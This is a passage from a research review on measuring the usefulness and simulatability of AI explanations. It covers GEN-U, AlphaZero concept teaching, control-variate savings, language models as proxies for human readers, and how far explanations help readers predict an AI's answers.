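Nobody appears to have published a replication of GEN-U with current models. The nearest recent studies test other scores. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* repeats and extends ConSim, Poché and colleagues' 2025 evaluation of explanations that describe a model's internal computations as concepts people can understand. Hong and Roth measured how much explanations helped GPT-5-mini. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* compared a language model's guesses with people's on some of the same items. In all three studies, the reader had to predict an AI's answer, not find the correct one.

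The 0.227 figure comes from one dataset and one pair of small reader models. It might be much lower with a current reader model, which would answer most of the questions correctly without a rationale, or higher with a model that makes better use of the rationale.

### Teaching chess to a machine, then to grandmasters

A study of chess used the same idea in a very different setting. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, wanted to teach people ideas from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays far better than any person. They looked for patterns in its internal activity that distinguished the moves it chose from worse ones. They called these patterns concepts. This produced far too many to show to people, so they used a machine student to choose among them:

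1. They found chess positions that illustrated a concept.
2. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the finished program in those positions (less than 20% of the time).
3. They trained this student to imitate the finished program on some of the positions.
4. They tested it on the others.

A student trained on positions from one concept improved much more on new positions from that concept than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. The researchers then removed 27.1% of the rest because those didn't seem new to human chess.

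Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the test. Each tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two rounds at random and never told the players which concept a puzzle illustrated.

All four improved. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before studying its solutions and 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards. The smallest individual improvement was from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15, and the largest from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12. Performance rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

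Schut and colleagues report an average improvement of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error seems too small. Scores rose for eight concepts and fell for two, with a total improvement of 11 puzzles. Because players can only solve whole puzzles, the standard error across concepts must be at least 0.32. The improvement may still be significant, but it is much less certain than reported.

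The test on grandmasters also had no control group. Players might have improved after studying any 12 of AlphaZero's solutions, or simply after realizing that the puzzles had surprising answers. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but think players this experienced would be less susceptible to it. The machine student's control was training on random positions, and the researchers could have given some grandmasters random positions too.

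For judging an automatic score, a more important gap is that the grandmasters never saw any of the concepts that the machine student had failed to learn. If people would have learned those just as well, the machine test did nothing to find concepts that people can learn. The study shows that some concepts that passed the test probably helped people too, but not that passing made a concept more likely to help.

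The score may not agree well with tests on people, because the student was an earlier version of the teacher and already represented chess in much the same way, while people bring habits of their own. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the paper, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) warned that teaching another AI may be inherently different from teaching people. They described a concept that involved giving up pieces, and sometimes the king's safety, to gain space on the board. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle on this concept before any teaching, but missed it in a new puzzle afterwards. The researchers concluded that the player hadn't learned the concept, perhaps because people give more priority to protecting the king.

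The grandmasters also often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the new puzzles but then chose another. They may have learned more than their scores show, and any test that counts only final answers could miss such learning.

### Combining the score with a few tests on people

A weak score can still reduce the amount of human testing needed if researchers use it alongside people's judgments. Suppose they want to know what share of 10,000 new rationales is useful. They could calculate GEN-U for all 10,000 and test a random sample on people. If the sample has higher GEN-U scores than the full set, it probably has a larger share of useful rationales too, so they would adjust their estimate downwards.

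This is the method that Chaganty and colleagues studied, which statisticians call control variates. Let $\bar{y}$ be the share of the sample that people found useful, $\bar{g}_{\text{sample}}$ the sample's average automatic score and $\bar{g}_{\text{all}}$ the average over the full set. The estimate is

$$\hat{\mu} = \bar{y} - \alpha\,(\bar{g}_{\text{sample}} - \bar{g}_{\text{all}}),$$

where $\alpha$ depends on how closely the score tracks people's judgments. If the two are unrelated, $\alpha$ is zero and the estimate is just the result from people. A bad score therefore wastes effort but doesn't systematically distort the answer. Estimating $\alpha$ from the same sample adds a small bias, which soon becomes negligible as the sample grows.

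If $r$ is the correlation between the score and people's judgments, the variance of the estimate shrinks at best to $1 - r^2$ of what it would be with people alone. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) expresses the same result as a saving: researchers need a fraction $r^2$ fewer human judgments for the same precision. The correlations in this table are illustrations, not estimates for GEN-U:

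| Correlation | Remaining variance | Judgments needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 910 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 510 |

A correlation of 0.3 thus saves only 9% of the work. Even 0.7 saves slightly less than half.

Disagreement between people reduces the saving further. No score can predict which of two judges will be stricter, so a score correlates less with individual judgments than with the average opinion. When Chaganty and colleagues asked people to rate the overall quality of summaries, about half the variation came from disagreement over the same summary. With that much disagreement, a perfect score would save only half of the judgments, a score with a correlation of 0.7 with the average opinion would save about 25%, and one with a correlation of 0.3 would save less than 5%.

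They actually saved between 7% and 13% on summaries and answers to questions. They saved more when they gave people a clearer task. When people corrected a summary instead of rating it, their disagreement fell to about a third of its previous level, relative to the real differences between summaries. Joshi and colleagues' crowdworkers also disagreed a lot, so a better test for people might save as much as a better automatic score.

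Theil's U can't replace $r$ in these formulas. Cases A and B have the same $U$, but using GEN-U to help estimate the share of useful rationales would reduce the number of human tests needed by about 12% in Case A and by less than 1% in Case B.

These savings don't account for the work of checking follow-ups for new questions. At Joshi and colleagues' rate, GEN-U would save human work only if it replaced more than three direct tests per question.

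## Can a language model stand in for the human reader?

GEN-U also assumes that if a rationale helps a reader model with a follow-up question, it will help a person too. Researchers often take this for granted. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses a trained model in place of people and cites an "established positive correlation" between such a model's results and people's judgments of usefulness. *ConSim* (2025) more cautiously says that model readers don't replace human studies but allow much larger experiments, which can show where a human study would be worthwhile. It cites only one earlier paper as evidence that the two kinds of study tend to agree.

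### The same task for models and people

Hong and Roth tested the assumption more directly in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 answer StrategyQA questions and explain each answer, both by reasoning step by step beforehand and by justifying it afterwards. Readers predicted these models' answers to follow-up questions, first without the explanation and then with it. GPT-3.5 Turbo and the stronger GPT-4.1 served as readers, or "judges".

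They made the follow-ups in seven ways. Three sets came from asking each of the explaining models to write questions. The other four followed fixed recipes:

- A *presupposition flip* changes an assumption. One original question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, and its follow-up supposed that someone had altered the Oscars to the size, shape and weight of pins.
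- *Lexical substitution* replaces the key term with a synonym or a broader term.
- *Scalar adjustment* makes a word such as "all" weaker or stronger.
- *Contextualization* adds one or two supporting facts to the question.

Explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 0.30 on average and the stronger judge's by about 0.15. The 28 people in the study, who saw only GPT-4's explanations, improved from 0.614 to 0.634. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

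The next table gives results for GPT-4's explanations. Gains are in percentage points, and the judges' gains are averages over the two kinds of explanation.

| Source or kind of follow-up | Weaker judge's gain | Stronger judge's gain | People's gain | People's accuracy, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 30 | 20 | −2 | 56% → 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 32 | 17 | 1 | 46% → 47% |
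| Written by Llama 3.3 | 34 | 19 | 0 | 58% → 58% |
| Presupposition flip | 30 | 22 | 4 | 36% → 40% |
| Lexical substitution | 35 | 20 | 4 | 76% → 80% |
| Scalar adjustment | 28 | 22 | 2 | 82% → 84% |
| Contextualization | 22 | 1 | 6 | 76% → 82% |

Contextualization questions produced the smallest gain for both judges and the largest for people. The stronger judge could already predict about 81% of GPT-4's answers to these questions without an explanation, so it had little room to improve. Across the three explaining models, lexical substitution gave the weaker judge its largest gain in four of six comparisons. Scalar adjustment and presupposition flips generally worked well for the stronger judge.

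Part of the difference between judges and people comes from the rules. The judges could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, but people had to choose yes or no. With GPT-4's step-by-step explanations, the stronger judge guessed on 64% of questions without the explanation and 81% with it. Its guesses were right 84% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, so the explanation mostly led it to guess more often. If the judge had picked yes or no at random instead of declining, its gain in accuracy from the explanation would have been about 7 points instead of 16, and the weaker judge's about 13 instead of 30.

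A few of the published figures can't be right. In one case, the weaker judge is reported as guessing on 33.2% of all questions but guessing correctly on 35.8% of them. That case is part of the lexical substitution row above, so the averages are more trustworthy than any single entry.

Hong and Roth also compared the judges' individual predictions with people's. The weaker judge gave the same answer as people 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them. The stronger judge matched people 57% of the time with or without explanations. Two readers who were right 63% and 86% of the time would agree on about 59% of yes/no questions even if their mistakes were unrelated. The agreement between the judges and people may therefore reflect little beyond how often each was right.

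### Why people gained so little

People wrote a short account of how they made each prediction, and four patterns stood out:

- Some explanations stated a rule that the AI also applied to the follow-up. One mentioned a program that gives eligible students free or cheaper school lunches, which helped a reader predict the AI's answer about how many students are guaranteed lunch.
- Some follow-ups were so close to the original that people were already right. An explanation that the National Zoo in Washington has no harbor seals only confirmed one reader's prediction.
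- Some follow-ups changed a condition that the explanation didn't cover. A reader who learned that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align" couldn't tell what the AI would answer once a condition had changed.
- Some explanations were persuasive but beside the point, and people abandoned a correct prediction because of them. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a reader took this to mean that the AI would call police officers' work dangerous.

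Only the first pattern makes people more accurate, but the second and fourth can also make them more confident. This may be why confidence rose so much more than accuracy.

The sample was too small to measure people's gain well. The participants were student volunteers, most of whom used language models often, and they worked with only 50 original questions. The overall gain was 14 or 15 more correct predictions out of 700. If more than about 50 predictions changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong, a net gain of 14 could easily be due to chance. If a fifth of all predictions changed, the study would need about 3,900 predictions to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain this small. The differences between kinds of question are even less certain, because each kind had only 100 predictions.

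The results make it unlikely that people gained 15 points. If we treat the predictions before and after the explanation as separate samples, the margin of error is about 5 points either way. A true gain of 7 points, like the stronger judge's after the coin-toss adjustment, is therefore barely possible, so models and people may differ less than the headline figures suggest.

### Agreeing on what an explanation implies

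Chen and colleagues got a more favorable result. They asked crowdworkers what answer, if any, an explanation implied to a follow-up question. Workers had to follow the explanation wherever it was relevant and use common sense only to fill gaps. To qualify, they had to get at least 9 of 11 test questions right. Three workers judged each follow-up, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then did the same task.

The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

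$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is how often two readers agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The second dataset in the table, Stanford Human Preference, is about choosing the better of two replies to a post.

| Dataset | Two people | GPT-3.5 and a person | GPT-4 and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
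| StrategyQA | 0.504 | 0.339 | 0.486 |
| Stanford Human Preference | 0.265 | 0.058 | 0.296 |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. This is a modest standard, since people agreed only moderately on StrategyQA and poorly on the preference data. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 as the reader for the preference data but kept human readers for StrategyQA.

By comparison, the 59% agreement in Hong and Roth's study would correspond to a kappa of only about 0.2 if yes and no were equally common. Agreement was probably lower partly because their participants had to guess even when the explanation didn't help. Chen and colleagues generated follow-up questions from the explanation itself and let readers answer that it implied nothing.

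Even if a model and a person agreed perfectly about what an explanation implies, they might not gain equally from reading it. One of Chen and colleagues' examples is "Omnivores can use chopsticks." Because pigs are omnivores, a person and a model should both recognize the implication that pigs can use chopsticks, but neither learns anything true about pigs from it.

A reader's gain from an explanation depends partly on what the reader could already answer, which agreement on implications doesn't measure. Suppose a person and a model give identical answers to ten questions after reading an explanation, and eight are correct. If the person had five right beforehand and the model had eight, the person gained three and the model gained nothing. Chen and colleagues' result is good evidence that GPT-4 can judge what a text implies, but a model can stand in for a person in GEN-U only if its improvement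 resembles a person's.

### A reader that already knows the answer

The question about 50 Cent and Jeffrey Atkins shows how badly a knowledgeable reader can do as a substitute. Suppose that three readers answer six follow-ups, such as whether Atkins performs under his own name and whether the two men would be likely to tour together. They answer with no rationale, with the helpful one that identifies Atkins as Ja Rule, and with the misleading one that calls him a good friend. These results are invented:

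| Reader | Right with no rationale | Right with the helpful one | Right with the misleading one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who doesn't know Atkins's stage name | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Strong model that knows all the facts | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Weak model that lacks the facts | 2 | 5 | 1 |

The person gains four correct answers with the helpful rationale and loses one with the misleading one. The strong model gains nothing from either, so its GEN-U is 0 for both. Its score therefore fails to distinguish the two rationales, which is a worse problem than underestimating how much the helpful one helps. The weak model's GEN-U is 1 for the helpful rationale and −1 for the misleading one, provided that any answers the model gets right with a rationale include those it already had right.

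Poché and colleagues found something similar in a task where models predicted how an AI would sort short biographies by profession. One explanation method described the AI's idea of a dentist with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another gave academic words such as "Professor" and "Faculty", which counted against the label "dentist". The reader model's average score was 0.712 with either method, although a person would probably learn much more about the AI from one than the other.

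Reader models can also share the AI's mistakes. Poché and colleagues chose their test texts so that the AI was wrong on half of them, so a reader who always gave the true category would score 50%. Yet on several datasets, a reader model that saw only the task description and the category names scored above 70%. It must have predicted at least 40% of the AI's mistakes without any information about the AI. People may not make the same mistakes as a language model, so they could need an explanation to predict mistakes that a reader model predicts without one. This problem affects tests of simulatability more than tests of human utility.

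The readers in these experiments had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering. Larger models might make better use of explanations, though they would also have more knowledge to begin with.

### Text that suits models better than people

A person who reads a long, repetitive text may lose the thread or give up, but a language model doesn't get tired. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, compared texts that are good for training models with texts that people find easy to follow. Their questions asked which of a person's jobs or other activities overlapped in time. They trained four small models on correct answers accompanied by one of four kinds of text:

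- the long reasoning traces of DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers
- summaries of those traces in under 100 words
- explanations written afterwards
- short traces, generated by a fixed rule, that named the type of overlap and the relevant fact

For three of the four models, training on the R1 traces produced the most accurate answers. The short rule-generated traces did worse than the summaries and explanations. People's ratings showed the opposite pattern. The researchers divided 100 people into four groups, one for each kind of text, and each person rated five examples from 1 to 5.

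| Rating | R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Rule-generated traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped me understand the conclusion | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Mentally demanding | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustrating | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), a shorter paper on the same study, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati report that the R1 and rule-generated traces differed significantly on every quality they tested.

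These results are only indirect evidence about reader models. The study measured people's opinions of the texts, which can be a poor guide to how much a text helps them. It also measured what models learned from thousands of texts, not what they gained from reading one. But it does show that texts that improve a model more can be harder for people to understand.

Models can even do well after training on text that would confuse a person. Bhambri and colleagues trained some models on reasoning traces that deliberately picked out the wrong fact but were followed by the right answer. For a question about where Morus Hasratyan worked while he was also at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966, the trace might pick out a job that ended in 1960, followed by the correct answer, the History Museum of Armenia. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, answered 63.9% of test questions correctly after this training,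 compared with 52.9% after training on correct traces and 60.3% after training on answers alone. The researchers suggest that the model learned the form of the traces and ignored their meaning. The larger Llama-3.1-8B did slightly better with correct traces than with wrong ones, and best with no traces.

A reader model trained on rationales may learn to use patterns in the text that mean nothing to a person, or to ignore the text altogether. This is a risk for GEN-U because Joshi and colleagues also trained their second reader model on rationales.

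### Weaker readers

A weaker model lacks some of the facts, as a human reader often does. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested whether weak models could use strong models' reasoning. They collected 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 models on mathematics, science and law-school logic questions. They showed each weak model the first few steps of a trace, then progressively more of it, and checked each time whether the model could solve the problem. A strong model's score was the weak models' average accuracy across all the lengths shown.

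The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, answered 81% of the questions correctly but ranked eleventh out of 12 for how much its traces helped. Kimi-K2-Thinking, which answered 70% correctly, ranked first. More accurate models tended to write slightly less helpful traces. A strong solver may skip steps that a weaker reader needs, which is a good reason not to use an equally strong model as the reader.

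The choice of weak reader made little difference to the ranking. The rankings from the two main readers, with 1 billion and 3.8 billion parameters, correlated at 0.90. Rankings from a 7-billion-parameter model correlated with theirs at 0.80 to 0.96. Removing the parts of traces in which the right answer had already appeared also left the ranking much the same, so simple copying doesn't explain the ranking.

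However, Roytburg and colleagues didn't test people, who might have ranked the traces differently. Kimi-K2's traces were among the longest and the second most repetitive, much like the R1 traces that people found so demanding. A weak model lacks knowledge as a novice does, but it will process more text than a novice is willing to read.

Hong and Roth's results also show that weakness alone doesn't make a model similar to a person, since the weaker judge's gain was further from people's than the stronger judge's was. A more promising approach is to select follow-up questions that the model and a sample of people get wrong about equally often without the rationale, then compare their gains when they have it. Researchers could also ask about invented facts that no reader could know in advance, but those questions wouldn't measure how well a rationale adds to what people already know.

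### When a model ranks explanations correctly

A reader model that misjudges how much explanations help people may still be useful if it ranks the explanations correctly. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, adapted five earlier human studies for 14 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 Opus. Agreement between the models' rankings of explanations or other options and the human results averaged 0.65, on a scale from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one.

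In the study closest to Joshi and colleagues' test, people learned about blood alcohol levels and then predicted new cases. Those who learned what would need to change to get a different result were right 63.6% of the time, compared with 61.4% for those who learned about causes and 59.0% for those given no explanation. Language models have probably already learned the formula for blood alcohol, so Kenny and colleagues made up a similar problem with meaningless labels such as "x1". For eight of the 14 models tested, the three conditions ranked in the same order as for people.

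This is encouraging, but a model that ranked the three conditions at random would get the order right one time in six, so we would expect about two correct rankings by chance. The models also shared training examples and test questions, which makes eight successes weaker evidence than eight independent ones. A model that does well on one task may also fail on another. Claude 4.8 Opus got the teaching order exactly right but scored −0.5 on a task of using explanations to improve a medical classifier.

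Kenny and colleagues compare a reader model to a badly calibrated thermometer, which can still show which of two rooms is warmer. Let $\mu_H(i)$ be people's average result with explanation $i$, and let $\epsilon(i)$ be the model's average result minus people's. The model is certain to rank explanations $i$ and $j$ correctly if

$$|\epsilon(i) - \epsilon(j)| < |\mu_H(i) - \mu_H(j)|.$$

A thermometer that always reads three degrees too high meets this condition because the errors cancel out when two readings are compared. Hong and Roth's stronger judge doesn't meet it. The judge was right 54% of the time without GPT-4's step-by-step explanations and 70% of the time with them, while people were right about 61% and 63% of the time. Its score was therefore 7 points too low without the explanations and 7 points too high with them, a 14-point change in error when people's results differed by only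 2 points. It still got the order right because its errors exaggerated people's gain instead of reversing it.

Reader models should therefore be better at comparing very different kinds of explanation than at comparing two similar rationales for the same question. This is a problem for using GEN-U in training, where a model must learn which of several similar rationales is slightly better.

### Panels and calibration

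Using several reader models makes a score less dependent on the quirks of any one model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* averages results from five reader models and also counts the explanations that lead all five to a wrong prediction. These made up 15.1% of explanations from the smallest Qwen 3 model and about 6% to 9% of those from the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models it examined. An explanation that misleads all five models seems more likely to mislead a person than one that misleads only one.

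But the models in a panel aren't independent. Three of the four readers that Poché and colleagues tested gave the same prediction about 85% of the time. If every model in a panel can already supply Ja Rule's real name, the panel's results will show no benefit from the helpful rationale. Asking one model many times doesn't solve this either because, as Kenny and colleagues point out, the variation in its answers needn't reflect the differences in how much people know and how carefully they read.

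The best safeguard is to calibrate model readers against people. Joshi and colleagues' released data make this fairly easy for StrategyQA, because they record how the crowd's answer changed with each rationale. Researchers could have several models answer the same questions with and without the rationales, choose the model whose answers change most like the crowd's, and confirm the match on questions they hadn't used to make the choice. They should compare the changes rationale by rationale, since two readers can have the same average gain but benefit from different rationales.

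StrategyQA has been public since 2021, so current models may have seen its questions and answers in training. A new set of questions would avoid this but require new tests on people. The calibration would also apply only to similar readers and rationales. A model that matches crowdworkers reading a few sentences written by GPT-3 might not match doctors reading several pages written by a current model.

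## What changes when the reader must predict the AI's answer?

GEN-U gives readers a point for answering a follow-up question correctly. Researchers could keep the same questions, rationales and readers but give the point for predicting the AI's answer. The test would then measure simulatability on new questions. Readers need clear instructions, because they might otherwise answer the question themselves. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, participants predicted the answers of a "robot" under instructions not to give their own view of the correct answer.

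An example from Chen and colleagues shows how much the method of marking an explanation matters. GPT-4 answered yes when asked whether it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich) in Casablanca. It explained that bacon is pork and that Casablanca is in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country where, for religious reasons, people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered no to that question.

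The rationale makes sense, and a reader who applies it to pork belly reaches the right conclusion. (StrategyQA's official answer about the BLT is yes, though Chen and colleagues point out that this may not be true of the real Casablanca.) The rationale therefore helped if the reader is marked against the correct answer, but misled if the reader is marked against GPT-4's answer.

### Four combinations

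A rationale can help the reader learn about the subject, predict the AI's answers, do both, or do neither. In another example from Chen and colleagues, an AI says eagles can fly because "all birds can fly". A reader who believes this will expect the AI to say that penguins can fly. The table below pairs each of the two rationales with two possible answers from the AI. Only the second row shows what an AI actually did.

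| Rationale | Follow-up | Reader's answer | Correct answer | AI's answer | Teaches the task | Reveals the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in Morocco seldom eat pork | Is pork belly hard to find in Casablanca? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| People in Morocco seldom eat pork | Is pork belly hard to find in Casablanca? | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| All birds can fly | Can penguins fly? | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
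| All birds can fly | Can penguins fly? | yes | no | no | no | no |

In the third row, the reader learns something false about birds but something true about the AI. That is bad for a biology student, but useful for someone deciding whether to trust the AI with biology.

The first two rows have the same text and differ only in what the AI does next. So you can't tell from reading a rationale whether it helps predict the AI's answers, although you can check whether it teaches the task with just an encyclopedia.

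### Predicting an AI by knowing the subject

A reader who knows the subject well can predict most of an accurate AI's answers without knowing anything about the AI. Suppose that an AI answers 80 of 100 yes/no follow-ups correctly, and that the reader gives the same answer whether the task is to be correct or to predict the AI. These numbers are invented:

| Rationale | Reader correct where the AI is right (of 80) | Reader correct where the AI is wrong (of 20) | Correct answers | AI's answers predicted |
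|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 48 | 12 | 60 | 56 |
| teaches the task | 72 | 18 | 90 | 74 |
| passes on the AI's mistakes | 48 | 0 | 48 | 68 |

The reader makes 18 more correct predictions with the rationale that teaches the task, even though they predict only two of the AI's 20 mistakes, down from eight. The rationale that passes on the AI's mistakes adds only 12 correct predictions and makes the reader worse at the task.

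More generally, let $a$ be the AI's accuracy on the follow-ups and $q$ the share of its mistakes that the reader repeats. The share of the AI's answers that the reader predicts, minus the share of questions that the reader gets right, is

$$(1 - a)(2q - 1).$$

The two scores therefore can't differ by more than the AI's error rate. If an AI is right 98% of the time, the scores differ by at most two percentage points, so testing whether readers can predict the AI is almost the same as testing whether they know the answers.

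### Precision and generality

Chen and colleagues scored explanations on two qualities, both of which depend on the follow-ups to which an explanation implies an answer. One is generality, the variety of those follow-ups. The other is *precision*, which is how often the implied answer matches the AI's actual one. If there are $n$ such follow-ups, $h_i$ is the answer that a reader infers for follow-up $i$ and $m_i$ is the AI's answer, then

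$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[h_i = m_i].$$

If "all birds can fly" implies answers about four birds and the AI's own answers match three of them, precision is 75%.

Precision on StrategyQA averaged 79.8%, ranging from 76.8% for explanations GPT-3.5 wrote after answering to 83.9% for those GPT-4 wrote after answering. Precision was higher, at 89.0%, on the task of choosing the better of two replies to a post, although the models were less accurate on that task (67% against 76%). An AI's mistakes can evidently be quite predictable. However, the two precision figures aren't strictly comparable, because GPT-4 replaced the human readers on the reply task.

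People also rated how plausible the StrategyQA explanations were. Chen and colleagues compared four explanations of each question and found a correlation of 0.012 between plausibility and precision. Different people's plausibility ratings correlated at 0.388, so noise in the ratings can't fully explain the low correlation. The BLT rationale is a typical example of an explanation that people would rate highly but that misleads them about what GPT-4 will answer. Generality was also unrelated to precision, so explanations that applied to more varied questions were no more or less reliable on them.

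Much better models have since replaced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so these results are now historical. They were also weak at the time because nobody predicted the answers without an explanation. The models answered about 76% of the original StrategyQA questions correctly. If they did equally well on the follow-ups, a reader who ignored the explanations but knew the correct answers would have had a precision of about 76%, nearly as high as the 79.8% that Chen and colleagues found.

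One of their checks shows that the explanations affected what readers inferred. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and made it justify the answer it had rejected. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, worse than a coin toss. The test can therefore detect a very bad explanation, but this result doesn't show how much a normal one adds to what the reader already knows.

### The gain from an explanation

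*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* makes the missing comparison. Five reader models predicted an AI's answer to a case with and without seeing its explanation of a similar one. The explanations came from 18 models in five families, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The test used 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets.

The explanations helped for all 18 models. They raised the readers' average accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which is 11.0% to 36.5% of the possible improvement (the Normalized Simulatability Gain, or NSG). Qwen 3 0.6B, the smallest model, had the lowest NSG, but Gemma 3 4B, which is also small, had the highest. NSG showed no clear trend with size among the proprietary models.

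Explanations helped partly by making readers less likely to predict that the AI would change its answer when it didn't. Without an explanation, readers made this mistake in 17% to 39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, depending on the reader. With one, they made it in 12% to 20%. An explanation might do this by showing which factors affect the AI's answer, or just by making the original answer seem better supported.

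NSG also varied widely by subject. It was 42.8% for predicting diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Some models' explanations of their moral choices made the reader's predictions worse. For Gemma 3 12B, the NSG on these dilemmas was −30.4%.

In one dilemma given to GPT-5.2, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight and explained that, with equal numbers on each side, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men. A reader who relied on the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue straight. These dilemmas have no agreed correct answer, so researchers can only check the reader's answer against the AI's.

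Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations left all five readers with a wrong prediction. Some of these may have failed to correct a mistake rather than caused it, because the paper counts them even if the readers were already wrong before seeing the explanation.

An AI's answer can also be hard to predict because it may change when someone asks the question again, while the correct answer stays the same. The researchers estimated that a perfect reader who always predicted the AI's most common answer would reach an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual figures were about 35% for both, so inconsistency explains less than half of the shortfall.

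### How much of the gain is about this particular AI?

An explanation may help readers predict an AI because it describes that AI, or because it contains facts and arguments that would help them predict any competent AI. To separate these two reasons, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* replaced each explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. The table uses the top three models in each family, and its last column is the third column divided by the second.

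| Family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with other families' explanations | Share of the gain that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

A model's own explanations were better than another model's for every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. The paper emphasizes this advantage, which is statistically significant. But about nine-tenths of the gain remained when the explanation came from a model that had no information about the one whose answers readers had to predict.

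In some cases, the advantage was decisive. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed how recently she had joined, while Claude's mentioned several factors, including her low salary, entry-level position and age. The next employee had been there longer and had more education. All five readers correctly predicted GPT-5.2's answer about her when given its own explanation, and all five were wrong when given Claude's.

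In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth exchanged explanations in the same way. A reader model predicted three small models' answers to questions about a Wikipedia passage. Seeing Llama 3 8B's step-by-step reasoning about one question raised the reader's rate of exactly predicting Llama's answer to another question by 24.0 percentage points. The same reasoning raised its accuracy by an average of 18.2 points when it predicted the answers of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the gain comes from information about the task, and a smaller part from information about the particular model.

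Even the difference of 5.8 points probably overstates the second part, because Llama may be easier to predict than the others. A fairer comparison keeps the models being predicted the same and changes only the reasoning. Mistral's and Qwen's own reasoning raised the reader's accuracy on their answers by 18.4 and 22.3 points, an average of 20.3. Llama's reasoning raised it by 18.2 points on the same two models, about 90% as much. This is close to the result in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, although the models, tasks and readers were different.

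Two of Hong and Roth's examples show how information about the task can help or hurt predictions. In one, the follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The AI noted in its reasoning that the passage mentions only an Office of *Western* Medicine. The reader then changed its prediction from a date to no answer, which was correct. This reasoning would help predict any model that reads the passage carefully.

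The other follow-up asked who was thought to have killed Tugh Temür, a Mongol emperor of China. The AI's reasoning said that El Temür had supposedly poisoned Kusala, not Tugh Temür, after a banquet the two had attended. The reader had correctly predicted that the AI would answer "El Temür", but after seeing the reasoning it switched to predicting no answer. That was a sensible conclusion from the reasoning, but the AI had confused Kusala with Tugh Temür, so the reader lost a point because it understood the passage better than the AI did.

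Some of the nine-tenths that transfers between models may be information about how language models behave rather than about the task. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they may share habits and mistakes that one model's explanation could reveal. Researchers could test this by checking whether another model's explanation helps readers predict the AI's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

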